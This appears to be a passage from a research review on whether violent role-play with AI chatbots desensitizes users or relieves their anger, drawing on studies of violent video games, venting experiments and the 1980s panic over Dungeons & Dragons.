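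Before and after those two weeks, each man lay in a brain scanner while an actor he believed was another participant received electric shocks. Participants rated how painful each shock was for the actor and how unpleasant it was for themselves, on scales from 0 to 100. On average, they rated the painful shocks 35 points more unpleasant than the painless ones. After the two weeks, this gap had shrunk by only 0.9 points more in the violent group than in the photography group.

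A result that isn't statistically significant can mean that a study was too small. Lengersdorff and colleagues therefore calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The unpleasantness ratings were 7.7 times as likely if the game had no effect as if it reduced empathy. For the ratings of the other man's pain, the figure was 3.1. The men also looked at violent pictures after the two weeks, and their ratings were 6.6 times as likely if the game hadn't desensitized them as if it had. The men who had killed in the game rated the violent pictures as slightly more unpleasant than the photographers did.

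These tests weren't equally sensitive. Lengersdorff and colleagues simulated how often each one would detect a real effect of *d* = 0.3, which is smaller than the 0.4 that Anderson's 2010 meta-analysis found for empathy and desensitization. The unpleasantness ratings during the shocks would have detected it 85% of the time. The ratings of violent pictures would have detected it only 25% of the time and wrongly supported "no effect" 18% of the time. The brain scans are even weaker evidence, because a man's response in the first scan barely predicted his response in the second. The experiment is good evidence that two weeks of play doesn't make men much less troubled by another person's pain, but weaker evidence about their reactions to violent pictures.

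The researchers also paid the men a bonus for performance, which gave them a financial reason to kill in the game. Lengersdorff and colleagues acknowledge that people who want to play violently may respond differently, an important limitation when applying the results to role-play. Regular gamers can also play for 16 hours in two weeks, more than twice as long as the men in the experiment did.

A 2018 experiment by Simone Kühn and colleagues lasted longer. They asked people to play *Grand Theft Auto V* for 30 minutes a day over two months, about 30 hours in total, and found no significant effect on empathy. But according to Lengersdorff and colleagues, Kühn's team didn't control how much people played or whether they did anything violent in the game, which also offers many nonviolent activities. Kühn's team also compared it with a very different game.

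### Habitual players who react normally

Some comparisons of existing players have also found no desensitization. Szycik, Mohammadi and colleagues (2017), in *Lack of Evidence That Neural Empathic Responses Are Blunted in Excessive Users*, scanned men who had played first-person shooters for at least two hours a day over at least four years, but not in the three hours before the scan. When shown drawings of people in distress, the players had the same brain responses as men who had never played violent games. The players scored higher on a measure of antisocial personality but not lower on empathy, so heavy players can differ from other people in ways unrelated to desensitization.

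Gao, Pan and colleagues (2017), in *Long-Time Exposure to Violent Video Games Does Not Show Desensitization on Empathy*, also found no difference between players and non-players in brain responses to other people's pain. Both studies used functional MRI, which tracks changes in blood flow. *Violent video games and the P300* (2021) measured the same electrical response as the earlier studies, in more people, and found no evidence of desensitization.

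| Study | People | Comparison | Reaction to violence or pain |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Carnagey and colleagues | 257 | Violent or non-violent game, 20 minutes | Weaker |
| Bartholow and colleagues | 39 | Players of violent or non-violent games | Weaker |
| Engelhardt and colleagues | 64 | Violent or non-violent game, 25 minutes | Weaker only in inexperienced players |
| Miedzobrodzka and colleagues | 50 analysed | Before and after 40 minutes of a violent game | Unclear |
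| *Violent video games and the P300* | 87 | Experienced and inexperienced players | No difference |
| Szycik and colleagues | 30 | Heavy players and non-players | No difference |
| Gao and colleagues | 35 | Players and non-players | No difference |
| Lengersdorff and colleagues | 89 | Violent or non-violent version, two weeks | No difference |

### Why the results conflict

Timing probably explains part of the disagreement. Most of the experiments that found weaker reactions tested people immediately after a violent game, when they may still have been tense, distracted or thinking about the game. Lengersdorff and colleagues point out that stress-like responses can last for minutes or hours and affect how people treat others. If the weaker reactions come from this temporary state, they should disappear with rest, whereas true desensitization should remain. Ubaradka and Khanganba (2025), who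 compared habitual players with viewers, make a similar point about the brief sessions in earlier experiments.

But timing doesn't explain why Bartholow's team found weaker responses in habitual players and the larger P300 study didn't. Small samples could explain the discrepancy. Szycik and colleagues scanned 15 people in each group, too few to rule out a moderate difference. They also didn't check whether their non-players watched a lot of violent films, which could have hidden a difference.

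The choice of comparison game may matter too. *Call of Duty* and *Sonic the Hedgehog* differ in much more than violence, even when researchers match games for how exciting people find them. Szycik and colleagues cite two studies that used violent and non-violent versions of the same game and found no difference in heart rate or skin conductance. *Kill the Enemy*, a 2025 review, lists studies on both sides and describes the evidence on desensitization as inconclusive.

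The claim that reactions to violence fade is fair for short-term effects. For lasting effects, experiments that assigned people to play repeatedly suggest either no loss of empathy or a small one, at least in adults. There is less evidence on teenagers, and the link with lower empathy in the Czech data depended on how researchers analysed them.

A brief effect could still matter more for chatbot users than for gamers. Console players usually put down the controller before talking to anyone. A chatbot user may pause a fight scene to answer an upset message from his girlfriend on the same phone, then return to the fight a minute later. If the violence makes him less sympathetic for even ten minutes, he will be answering her while it still affects him. Researchers don't seem to have tested this.

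### Guilt that fades with repetition

The clearest evidence that desensitization carries over from one game to another comes from an experiment on guilt. In *Repeated Play Reduces Video Games' Ability to Elicit Guilt*, Grizzard, Tamborini and colleagues (2017) had people play the same violent game on four days, either as a United Nations soldier or as a terrorist. On the fifth day, everyone played a new game as a terrorist.

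Over the first four days, players felt gradually less guilty about the original game. On the fifth day, people who had spent those four days playing as a terrorist felt less guilty about the new game than people who had played as a United Nations soldier. Both groups had repeatedly played a violent game, but only the terrorists' violence lacked a good excuse, so exposure to violence alone doesn't explain the difference.

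The change of role could have exaggerated the result. Players who had been United Nations soldiers switched from hero to villain, and the contrast may have made them feel unusually guilty. A third group that played only on the fifth day would have shown whether the players who had been terrorists all along had become less sensitive or the former soldiers had become more sensitive.

The experiment was also meant to test whether the effect extends to real life, but the reported carry-over is from one game to another. According to the University at Buffalo (2016), where Matthew Grizzard worked, it was still unknown why guilt fades and why the fading carries over to similar games. Players may stop caring about harm. Or they may learn to see game characters as targets rather than people, which should leave their guilt about real victims unaffected. A player who apologizes after accidentally hurting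 a friend but feels nothing about the terrorist game would fit the second explanation.

These results suggest that a user who feels guilty the first time Tam hits a man who has surrendered will probably feel less guilty after a week of similar role-play, even with a new victim, which would remove one reason to stop. The guilt may fade more slowly than it does in a game, because the chatbot, playing Orrin, can respond to each excuse and remind the user of what he has just done. But it may also fade faster, because the user can delete any reply that makes him uncomfortable.

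### Text without pictures or sound

Almost all of this evidence concerns moving images or photographs, and typed violence may provoke a weaker initial reaction. People in the virtual version of Milgram's experiment reacted less when the woman's answers appeared as text, though she didn't protest in that condition. Nobody seems to have measured how strongly users' bodies respond when a victim played by a chatbot begs in writing, let alone whether that response weakens over time.

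Some evidence suggests that repeated text can dull moral reactions. In an experiment reported in 2023, Raunak Pillai, Lisa Fazio and Daniel Effron texted 607 American adults headlines about corporate wrongdoing, such as a cosmetics company harming animals. After 15 days, participants judged the wrongdoings they had read about repeatedly to be less unethical than new ones, and more repetitions generally made them more lenient. The experiment shows that repetition can change how bad an act seems even without pictures or interactivity.

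The study is weaker evidence for generalization, because the effect appeared as a difference between familiar and unfamiliar wrongdoings. If reading about one company's cruelty had made participants equally lenient towards every company, there would have been no such difference. By analogy, a chatbot user might come to judge Tam's attack on Orrin less harshly but still be as shocked as ever by a beating in the news. The headlines also presented the wrongdoing as real, whereas the user knows that he and a chatbot invented Orrin.

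Generalization usually depends on similarity, and reading about a broken nose has little in common with seeing one. Someone who gets used to reading "he screams" will probably still jump at a real scream. But "please stop, you're scaring me" looks the same whether it comes from a chatbot or a partner. If role-play numbs people to real suffering, the effect should be easiest to find in their reactions to written distress, such as a frightened message from someone they know. A study that showed chatbot users only photographs of injuries could miss it. This prediction is an inference from how generalization usually works.

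### More repetition and more intensity

A chatbot user can replay the same violent scene, such as a tavern fight, every night for a year. In experiments with repeated play, guilt and arousal faded over days, at least in response to the same kind of game, and it is reasonable to expect the same in chats. No experiment has lasted hundreds of hours, so it is unknown whether that much play would have effects that seven hours of *Grand Theft Auto* did not.

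A chatbot can also vary a violent scene each time. New details should slow habituation, since people react again when something surprises them, but once a weaker reaction has developed, the variety might help it spread to other scenes. In a small 1998 experiment by Melissa Rowe and Michelle Craske, people treated for a fear of spiders kept their gains better if they had practised with several tarantulas rather than one. Similarly, someone who role-plays beating several different characters might become less sensitive to victims in general, while someone who replays one scene would become less sensitive only to its victim. Nobody has tested this with violence in fiction.

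A user can also make the next scene more brutal when the current one grows dull. If Orrin's begging no longer affects the user, he can have Tam break Orrin's fingers, and when he gets used to that, he can bring in Orrin's wife. A film viewer can look for a more violent film, but a chatbot user can get exactly the next step he wants within seconds, unless a filter blocks it. Therapists often treat phobias in a similar order, starting with a picture of a spider and moving on only when the patient has calmed down. A user who escalates gradually could therefore get used to scenes that would have made him close the app on the first day.

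This depends on his wanting to keep the original thrill, and many users may not. Someone who gets bored with beating Orrin can make the two characters friends or stop for the night. Users may also escalate for reasons other than numbness, such as curiosity about what the filter allows or a plot that has been building towards a murder.

Complete chat histories could help to show whether violence escalates because users' reactions fade or because the plot calls for it. If fading reactions cause the escalation, users should turn to more brutal scenes after several similar ones in quick succession, and milder scenes should satisfy them again after a few weeks away. If the plot causes it, violence should rise towards the climax of each story and fall when a new one begins, however often the users have played before. The histories would have to include deleted replies, since users have read those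 too. Even a clear pattern of fading reactions would show only that users had become used to the fiction. Researchers would have to measure users' responses to real people to find out whether they had also become less sensitive to them.

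## Catharsis: whether acting out violence relieves it

Rehearsal and desensitization would both make real violence more likely. Many people expect the opposite because they think a man who takes out his anger on Orrin will have less left to take out on his girlfriend. This idea, called the catharsis hypothesis, is much older than psychology.

### From Greek tragedy to the laboratory

In the *Poetics*, written in the fourth century BC, Aristotle claimed that tragedy arouses pity and fear and so brings about a *katharsis*, or cleansing, of such emotions. He didn't explain the term, and scholars still disagree over whether he meant that tragedy gets rid of these emotions, refines them or helps the audience understand them. He was writing about people who watch a play, and about pity and fear rather than anger.

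In 1857, the German philologist Jacob Bernays argued that Aristotle meant "catharsis" as a purge in the medical sense. In the 1890s, Sigmund Freud and Josef Breuer treated patients by having them recall a painful event together with the feelings they had held back. They thought that an injured person got full relief only from an adequate reaction, such as revenge. *Does Venting Anger Feed or Extinguish the Flame?* (Bushman, 2002) traces to these ideas the modern "hydraulic" model of anger, in which frustration builds up like pressure in a closed container until the person lets it out or explodes.

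The American psychologist Seymour Feshbach gave the hypothesis some of its best early support. In a 1955 experiment, insulted students who wrote imaginative stories were less hostile towards the experimenter afterwards than those who did other tasks. This experiment is unusually close to role-play, because angry people were writing fiction, but the stories may simply have distracted them from the insult. In 1961, Feshbach found that insulted students were also less aggressive after a boxing film than after a neutral one. Leonard Berkowitz and Edna Rawlings cast doubt on that result in 1963, when they found that a boxing film left angry students more hostile if they believed that the beaten man deserved it.

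An experiment can test the catharsis hypothesis by comparing angry people who vent in fiction with equally angry people who do nothing for the same length of time. The hypothesis is supported if those who vent are less aggressive afterwards. If a user's anger falls from 8 out of 10 to 5 during half an hour of role-play, but would have fallen to 4 had he done nothing, the role-play has slowed his recovery, even though he feels calmer than when he started.

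### Hitting a punching bag

Bushman's experiment included a group that did nothing. Six hundred students each wrote a paragraph about abortion and got it back with terrible marks and the comment "This is one of the worst essays I have read!" They were told the critic was another student, but there was no such student.

A third of the students then hit a punching bag for as long as they liked while thinking about the critic and looking at a supposed photograph of that person on a screen. Another third hit the bag while thinking about getting fit and looking at a picture of someone exercising. The rest sat quietly for two minutes. All of them rated their mood and played a game in which they could blast the critic with noise.

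| | Hit the bag, thought of the critic | Hit the bag, thought of fitness | Sat quietly |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Anger (15 to 75) | 29.8 | 27.3 | 26.3 |
| Positive mood (10 to 50) | 30.1 | 29.7 | 29.6 |
| Aggression (average of all students = 0) | 0.21 | 0.01 | −0.21 |

The students who thought of the critic while hitting the bag ended up angrier (*d* = 0.31) and more aggressive (*d* = 0.30) than those who sat quietly. Catharsis theory predicts the opposite, that they would be the least angry and aggressive. One man became so angry that he punched a hole in the laboratory wall. Physical effort doesn't explain the result, because the students who thought of the critic hit the bag fewer times than those who thought about fitness (112 compared with 128).

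The fitness group's level of aggression was between those of the other two groups and didn't differ significantly from either. The experiment is therefore good evidence against hitting a bag while thinking about an enemy, but weaker evidence that hitting a bag is harmful in itself.

One problem with the noise test is that researchers have some freedom in choosing a score. Elson (2014) describes versions that record the volume of the blast, its duration or both. Bushman combined the two and reports the same pattern for each measure alone. A bigger problem in applying these results to role-play is that people who role-play violence have chosen to, whereas few of the students wanted to vent by hitting a punching bag. Only 6% of the men and 1% of the women rated it as their first choice from a list of ten activities.

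### Calming down compared with letting it out

*A meta-analytic review of anger management activities that increase or decrease arousal* (Kjærvik and Bushman, 2024) pooled 154 research reports with 10,189 participants. It compared activities that calm the body, such as meditation and slow breathing, with activities that excite it, such as running and hitting things. Effects are measured in *g*, which is almost the same as *d* but corrects for small samples. A negative *g* means less anger, hostility or aggression.

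| Activity | Effect (*g*) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| All calming activities | −0.63 | −0.82 to −0.43 |
| All exciting activities | −0.02 | −0.13 to 0.09 |
| Aggressive exciting activities, such as punching bags, rage rooms and paintball | −0.03 | −0.12 to 0.05 |
| Jogging | 0.71 | 0.07 to 1.42 |
| Ball sports | −0.36 | −0.67 to −0.05 |

Aggressive activities made almost no difference to anger on average. This is evidence against catharsis, but also against Bushman's earlier comparison of venting to using gasoline to put out a fire, since people who vented ended up no angrier on average. Kjærvik and Bushman suggest that ball sports reduced anger because they involve play, which people enjoy. If so, role-play might also help because it is fun, although the estimate for ball sports is based on only seven results.

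Differences between study designs may explain why so many people believe in venting. When researchers only compared people before and after an exciting activity, anger and aggression fell (*g* = −0.18). When they used a separate comparison group, there was no such drop (*g* = 0.08, with a confidence interval that included zero). Anger that fades by itself could produce this pattern. A user who notices that he is calmer after an hour of beating Orrin is only comparing how he felt before and after.

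The figure for calming activities also needs some caution. Among people whom researchers had provoked, the effect was only −0.22, and the confidence interval just reached zero. It was −0.68 when people rated themselves but −0.10 when others rated them. Kjærvik and Bushman write that calming activities worked "even when participants were provoked", which is a stronger claim than their results justify.

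Typed role-play doesn't fit neatly into either category, because typing takes little physical effort. A furious argument might raise the user's pulse, while a long scene of Tam apologizing and Orrin grumbling over a drink might lower it. Going by these results, someone who wants to calm down would do better with the second scene, though nobody seems to have compared the two.

### Why venting can keep anger alive

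Bushman's explanation is rumination, or dwelling on one's bad mood and what caused it. He draws on Berkowitz's theory that memory links aggressive thoughts with angry feelings and urges to act, so reviving one revives the others. A student who pictures the critic while hitting the bag keeps renewing anger that would otherwise fade.

Earlier experiments fit this explanation. In a 1998 study by Cheryl Rusting and Susan Nolen-Hoeksema, angered students spent 20 minutes writing either about their feelings or about dull topics such as the layout of the local post office. Those who wrote about their feelings were angrier afterwards. In 1974, Vladimir Konečni found that solving maths problems made people less aggressive towards someone who had insulted them.

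Rumination may also weaken self-control. In four studies reported in *Understanding Impulsive Aggression*, Denson, Pedersen and colleagues (2011) found that provoked people who ruminated had less self-control, and identified both angry rumination and reduced self-control as links between provocation and aggression. Someone who spends an evening dwelling on a grievance could therefore end up angrier and less able to hold back.

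A chatbot can keep a grievance going longer than a punching bag can. If a user has the chatbot play his manager, it can produce new insults that he has to answer. But it can also apologize or change the subject. If rumination is the cause, the time a user spends thinking about his real manager should matter more than how many blows he types.

Psychological Self-Help, an online self-help text, objects that hitting a bag in a laboratory is hardly catharsis in the therapeutic sense and that Freud would have seen it differently. The objection is fair, because Freud and Breuer's patients talked through painful memories with a doctor. Bushman's experiment can't show that expressing an emotion never helps, but it is evidence against the popular advice to picture someone's face on a pillow and punch it. A user who beats up a fictional version of his manager is following much the same advice.

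### Feeling better without becoming less aggressive

Many people feel better after violent entertainment. In an experiment by Christopher Ferguson and Stephanie Rueda, 103 young adults did a frustrating task and were then split into four groups, which played a non-violent game, a violent game as a hero, a violent game as a villain, or no game. According to TAMIU (2010), the Texas university where Ferguson worked, the results suggest that violent games reduce depression and hostile feelings through "mood management", which means using entertainment to change how one feels.

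That summary overstates the experiment's support for venting. In the published study, the randomly assigned game made no difference to aggressive behaviour. People who had played more violent games in the past were less hostile and depressed after the task. They may have learned to use games to recover from frustration, or frustrating tasks may have bothered them less to begin with. With only about 26 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a modest effect of the games in either direction.

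Playing violent video games may also lower stress hormones. PsyPost's *Violent video games decrease stress hormones study finds* describes an experiment in which 54 men played a violent or non-violent passage of *Uncharted 4* for 25 minutes. But lower stress hormones don't show that someone will treat other people better.

*Why do habitual violent video game players believe in the cathartic effects* (2022) proposes that regular players notice their improved mood and mistake it for a drop in aggressive feelings. A chatbot user could make the same mistake if he feels better after role-playing a tavern fight and concludes that he is less angry.

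Enjoying revenge could even make it more tempting. David Chester and Nathan DeWall reported in 2017 that rejected people felt better after taking revenge, for instance by sticking pins into a virtual voodoo doll. If hurting a representation of someone reliably improves a person's mood, he has a reason to do it again the next time he is angry, and the same scene could give him both relief and practice at revenge.

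People may also seek violent entertainment because they have heard that it relieves anger. In an experiment described in the Association for Psychological Science's *The ignorant and the furious*, angry students were much more interested in violent games than other students, but only if they believed in catharsis. By contrast, *Seeking solace, not catharsis* (Seetahul and Greitemeyer, 2024) reports two studies in which frustration made people less interested in violent games, regardless of how much they had played before. These results suggest that anger doesn't automatically create a need for violent fiction.

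Believing in catharsis doesn't seem to make it work, either. In 1999, Bushman, Roy Baumeister and Angela Stack had students read a fake article for or against venting and then hit a punching bag. Those who had read the article in favour of venting were more aggressive afterwards.

The hydraulic model also implies that a person who vents should react less to a later insult. *Null Effects of Game Violence, Game Difficulty, and 2D:4D Digit Ratio* (2019) assigned 275 men to either a more violent or a less violent version of the same shooter, then provoked them. The violence of the game didn't predict how aggressively they responded. This result supports neither catharsis nor the idea that a single violent session makes people noticeably more aggressive.

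### What chatbot users get out of it

Chatbots appeal to people who want a private outlet. Ma and colleagues call Character.AI a "socio-emotional sandbox", where users can try out social roles and express emotions. Namvarpour and colleagues found that users also valued companion chatbots for comfort, and they cite research suggesting that people disclose more when they feel less exposed to judgment. Someone may be able to describe to a chatbot a humiliating event that he couldn't tell a friend about.

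The moral argument for such an outlet depends on what the user would otherwise have done. If a chatbot can't be hurt, a man who screams at it when he would otherwise have screamed at his girlfriend has spared her that outburst, whatever happens to his anger. The argument doesn't apply if he would otherwise have gone to bed.

Users are the best source on whether they feel relieved, but they can't observe how they would have behaved without the chat. Relief can also lead users to rely on role-play. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, analysed 334 Reddit entries about addictive chatbot use and identified "escapist roleplay" as one of three types. They note that in theories of addiction, people repeat a habit partly because it removes an unpleasant feeling. A user could be right that role-play relieves his anger and still gradually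 stop trying other ways to relieve it. Shen and colleagues deliberately looked for people who described problems, so their study doesn't show how often this happens.

### Attacking a stand-in for a real person

The case for catharsis is weakest when the role-play targets someone the user knows. The user acts aggressively while thinking about the person who angered them, as did the most aggressive group in Bushman's experiment. Russell Geen and Michael Quanty concluded in a 1977 review, which Bushman summarizes, that venting can lower bodily arousal only if people direct it at the person who provoked them and don't expect retaliation. Venting at a substitute didn't lower it, and a chatbot playing the user's manager is a substitute.

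*Examining the effects of perspective taking, taking revenge, and distraction* (DiBlasi, 2026) reports a result that looks more favourable. In the study, 107 students spent ten minutes writing about a time when they had wanted revenge, which raised their average anger from 16.6 to 20.4 on a scale from 15 to 60. For another ten minutes, they either stuck pins into a virtual voodoo doll representing the person they had wanted revenge on, described the event in the first person from that person's point of view, or wrote about the past week's weather.

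| Second task | Anger before it | Anger after it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Voodoo doll | 21.9 | 19.4 |
| Other person's point of view | 19.7 | 20.9 |
| Weather | 19.5 | 16.1 |

Anger fell among the students who used the doll, but it fell slightly more among those who wrote about the weather. The doll may have had no effect beyond occupying the students for ten minutes. The experiment had no group that simply waited, and it measured anger rather than aggression. The reported group sizes also add up to 119 rather than 107, so the averages are somewhat uncertain. DiBlasi advises against using the doll as a treatment because it might teach people to become aggressive when they are angry.

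The evidence therefore suggests that a user who has Tam beat up a character with his manager's name and habits will probably calm down eventually, but no sooner than if he had done something else. He may also become slightly more aggressive if the scene keeps the real grievance in his mind.

### Playing an unrelated fight

A tavern fight with a cheating carter has nothing to do with the user's manager, so it might distract the user. Bushman's fitness group is the nearest comparison, since those students acted aggressively while thinking about something else. They were no calmer than the students who sat quietly, though not significantly angrier.

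If the relief comes from distraction, the violence may be unnecessary. Sestir (2010) reports experiments in which non-violent games reduced aggressive thoughts, feelings and behaviour, while violent games increased aggression. A story in which Tam and Orrin search for a lost horse might calm an angry user more than one in which they fight.

A defender of violent fantasy could reply that an angry person can't concentrate on a story about a lost horse. Someone who finds only violent stories absorbing might be more distracted from the fight by one, and that could outweigh some of the aggressive thoughts it brings to mind. A fair experiment would let angry people choose their own story and compare them with people who waited without one. It would also have to check that the story stayed unrelated to what had angered them, because users can easily make a character such as Orrin repeat their own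 manager's insults.

### Rewriting a painful event

Some users may want to put a bad experience into words rather than attack anyone. The closest research is on expressive writing, in which people write privately about an upsetting experience and how they felt. In a 1986 experiment by James Pennebaker and Sandra Beall, students wrote for 15 minutes on each of four days. Those who wrote about both the facts of an upsetting experience and their feelings about it felt worse straight afterwards, but visited the student health centre less often over the next six months than students who wrote about trivial topics.

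Later research found that such benefits are small. Joanne Frattaroli pooled 146 experiments in 2006 and found an average effect of *r* = 0.075, or about *d* = 0.15. The experiments mostly measured health and well-being, so they provide little evidence about whether people become less aggressive.

Writing about a trauma may help even if the writer didn't live through it. In 1996, Melanie Greenberg, Camille Wortman and Arthur Stone asked women who had been through a trauma to write about it, about an imaginary trauma or about something trivial. Over the following month, the women in both trauma groups made fewer visits to a doctor for illness than those who wrote about trivial things. One explanation is that people gain confidence from handling strong emotions in a situation they control. Role-play users have a good deal of control, since they can change the ending or delete a reply they can't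 bear.

Expressive writing and rumination can both involve writing about one's feelings, so it isn't obvious why one should help and the other harm. The difference may partly depend on when the effects are measured. DiBlasi's students became angrier after ten minutes of writing about revenge. This fits Pennebaker and Beall's finding that writers feel worse at first, but DiBlasi didn't follow up with the students to see whether they benefited later.

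Viewpoint may also matter. In 2012, Dominik Mischkowski, Ethan Kross and Bushman found that provoked students who replayed the insult as a distant observer were less angry and aggressive than those who replayed it through their own eyes. Chatbots usually address the user as "you", which puts them back inside the scene. Someone rewriting a quarrel with a chatbot might end up less angry if they told it in the third person, though nobody appears to have tested this.

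Seeing the event from the offender's perspective isn't a reliable remedy either, since it didn't reduce anger among DiBlasi's students. DiBlasi suspected, from a quick reading of their answers, that many had kept ruminating. Replaying abuse may also distress survivors more than they can manage alone.

### Time that replaces violence

Violent role-play could prevent harm by keeping people busy, even if it doesn't relieve any anger. A man who spends Saturday night fighting a chatbot character on his phone can't get into a fight outside a bar at the same time. The laboratory experiments on venting can't test this claim because it is about how people spend their time.

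The best evidence comes from a 2009 study in which the economists Gordon Dahl and Stefano DellaVigna compared American assault records with cinema audiences for violent films from 1995 to 2004. For every extra million people who watched a violent film on a given day, violent crime fell by 1.1% to 1.3% between 6 p.m. and midnight. It fell by more between midnight and 6 a.m., after most of the audience had left. They found no sign that the assaults had merely been postponed to the next three weeks.

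Dahl and DellaVigna attribute this to how the audience spends the evening, not to catharsis. They argue that violent films attract people who are more likely to commit assaults, and that an evening at the cinema replaces riskier activities, especially drinking. A comedy that attracted the same people would presumably have a similar effect.

Violent role-play might attract such people too, but it keeps them out of fewer dangerous situations. A user can chat in a bar or beside a partner he is angry with, and can switch within seconds to sending her threats. Role-play is therefore more likely to replace fights between strangers than abuse at home or by text.

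Any protection would also have to outweigh any harm role-play does at other times. Suppose a man spends ten evenings a month in a bar, with the same small risk of a fight each time, and role-play keeps him at home on two of them. His monthly risk falls by 20%. If role-play also makes him more aggressive, the risk on each of the remaining eight evenings would have to rise by 25% to cancel the benefit (0.8 × 1.25 = 1). Effects as small as those in the long-term studies of violent games might well not raise it that much. But if he would have spent those two evenings reading or asleep, role-play prevents no fights, and even a slight increase in aggression does net harm.

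Researchers could test whether role-play prevents violence by studying what happens when a large platform goes offline unexpectedly. If it does, assaults should rise during the outage, most of all among heavy users. But police records don't identify those users, who are probably too small a part of the population for any change to show up in national crime figures.

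## Evidence from tabletop and live role-playing games

Tabletop role-playing games, in which friends act out invented fights, are the closest precursor to violent role-play with a chatbot. Campaigners in the 1980s blamed these games for suicides and murders, which led psychologists to study the players. Researchers have since interviewed players about scenes far more disturbing than ordinary fights.

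### The tavern fight at a table

In *Dungeons & Dragons*, which Gary Gygax and Dave Arneson published in 1974, one person, the game master, describes the setting and speaks for everyone the players meet. Each player controls one character, and dice decide whether risky actions succeed. *Let Your Clients Fight Dragons* (Henrich and Worthington, 2021) describes sessions that usually last several hours, in stories that run for weeks or years.

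The fight between Tam and Orrin would sound much the same at a table as in a chat. A player says, "I grab Orrin by the collar," and the game master replies, "Orrin smirks. The whole room is watching you." Nobody has written the ending, and players can try anything they can put into words. Stackpole (1989), in *Game Hysteria and the Truth*, traces this freedom to a 1969 war game between Romans and Britons. A player, fooling around, announced that his druid was calling down lightning on a war elephant, and Arneson, the referee, took the elephant off the board.

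Michael Stackpole, who designed role-playing games, wrote that all of them had rules for combat. He rejected a critic's description of *Dungeons & Dragons* as "nonstop combat and violence", because the amount depends on the story a group chooses. In his own games, he made fights very deadly to give players a reason to avoid them.

Some groups play in writing, by post or on internet forums. In live-action role-playing, or larp, players walk around and act out what their characters do. Most research concerns people who play in the same room, where a player whose character hits a man lying on the floor must say so in front of everyone.

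### The campaign against *Dungeons & Dragons*

In August 1979, student James Dallas Egbert III disappeared from Michigan State University. Police found what looked like a game map in his room, and the press linked his disappearance to *Dungeons & Dragons*. In 1982, Irving Pulling, a Virginia teenager who played the game at school, killed himself. His mother, Patricia Pulling, believed that a curse on his character in the game had driven him to it. She unsuccessfully sued the school's principal and founded a group called Bothered About Dungeons & Dragons.

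In 1985, her group and the National Coalition on Television Violence asked the Federal Trade Commission to require warning labels on role-playing games. According to The Escapist, their petition cited nine suicides, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission took over the case and eventually rejected the petition.

The campaigners' theories were much like today's theories about chatbots. *Relationship of Role-Playing Games to Self-Reported Criminal Behaviour* (Abyeta and Forest, 1991) quotes a Christian group's claim that the games "can desensitize players to murder, suicide, rape, torture". Pulling also had a version of the rehearsal hypothesis. *The Pulling Report* (Stackpole, 1990) quotes her advice to police that some players had begun to react to real situations as they would in a game.

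Stackpole looked into the deaths that the campaign publicized most and found evidence against its explanations, often in the same newspapers that had first reported them. Egbert had gone into the tunnels under his dormitory to attempt suicide, after years of pressure to succeed and heavy drug use. He told the detective hired by his parents that the game had nothing to do with his disappearance. He killed himself a year later, and Stackpole complains that campaigners ignored the gap. In another case, a detective had "no doubt" that the game caused the deaths of two brothers, but their mother said that the older one had been afraid of his sentence for stealing a car.

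Parents can be wrong about why a child died, whether they blame a game or defend it, so a family's denial doesn't prove that the game played no part. But the campaign kept counting such deaths after there was no longer evidence linking them to games. It also presented evidence selectively. Pulling reprinted a newspaper story about a shooting with its last page cut up and rearranged so that the story ended with a police chief blaming role-playing games.

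By 1987, Pulling's list had 125 deaths, about half of them murders. Stackpole compared it with the number of suicides expected among players if the game had no effect. Pulling herself put the number of players at 4 million, and about 12 in every 100,000 Americans aged 15 to 24 killed themselves each year. At that rate, about 480 players would kill themselves each year (4,000,000 × 12 / 100,000), far more than all the deaths on the list.

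This is a good reason to dismiss the list as evidence against the game. But Stackpole, who made his living from the games he was defending, goes too far when he claims that the statistics suggest "quite the opposite". A collection of press cuttings misses most deaths, so comparing it with an estimate of all deaths doesn't show whether players killed themselves more or less often than other people.

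Joseph Laycock, a scholar of religion, argued in his 2015 book *Dangerous Games* that the campaigners themselves were lost in a fantasy in which they were heroes fighting a satanic conspiracy. Pulling's claim that 8% of people in the Richmond area were involved in satanic worship fits his argument. She reached that figure by wrongly adding 4% of teenagers to 4% of adults. Laycock's account explains how the panic lasted so long on so little evidence, but it does not show that the games were harmless.

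### Testing the players

Psychologists first checked whether players were unusually disturbed. Simón (1987), in *Emotional stability pertaining to the game of Dungeons & Dragons*, gave players a standard personality questionnaire, the 16 PF, and found no significant correlation between emotional stability and years of play. Simón (1998), in *Emotional stability pertaining to the game of Vampire*, reported the same result for a horror game in which people play vampires.

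Other studies compared players with people who didn't play. DeRenard and Kline (1990), in *Alienation and the Game Dungeons and Dragons*, measured whether players felt cut off from society. Abyeta and Forest asked about 20 kinds of offence, from traffic violations to sexual assault. Carter and Lester (1998), in *Personalities of Players of Dungeons and Dragons*, measured depression, suicidal thoughts and personality in men. The last column of the table is calculated from each study's size and gives the smallest difference between two averages that the study would have an 80% chance of detecting.

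| Study | Players | Non-players | Main result | Detectable difference (*d*) |
|---|---:|---:|---|---:|
| DeRenard and Kline | 35 | 35 | Few differences in alienation | 0.7 |
| Abyeta and Forest | 20 | 25 | No link between playing and crime | 0.9 |
| Carter and Lester, depression | 20 | 76 | No significant difference | 0.7 |
| Carter and Lester, personality | 20 | 21 | No significant difference | 0.9 |

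The effects of violent video games are usually between *d* = 0.1 and 0.4, and these studies would probably have missed an effect of that size. In Carter and Lester's study, for example, players averaged 0.35 points on the question about suicidal thoughts and non-players averaged 0.18. That difference of about *d* = 0.4 is in the direction Pulling would have predicted, but with only 20 players it isn't statistically significant. It could easily be due to chance, though the study can't rule out a real difference.

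DeRenard and Kline found that 17% of players felt their lives lacked meaning, compared with 46% of non-players. But players who spent more money on the game (*r* = 0.61) or played more often (*r* = 0.42) tended to feel this more often. An average for all players can therefore hide problems among the most devoted. The game may have made its keenest players unhappy, or unhappy people may have become more involved in the game because they were looking for a purpose.

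Abyeta and Forest predicted that players would report committing more crime, but found no sign of this. Psychoticism, a personality trait that includes a lack of sympathy for others, did predict crime. They suggest that people blamed the games because a vivid suicide is easier to remember than millions of uneventful evenings of play.

None of these studies could provide much evidence about suicide or murder. Seventy-five players took part in the three comparisons. At the usual rate for young Americans, a group of that size would have one suicide about every 110 years, or every 55 years if the game doubled the risk. The researchers also recruited mainly students and members of a campus club, and people in serious trouble are less likely to be in either group.

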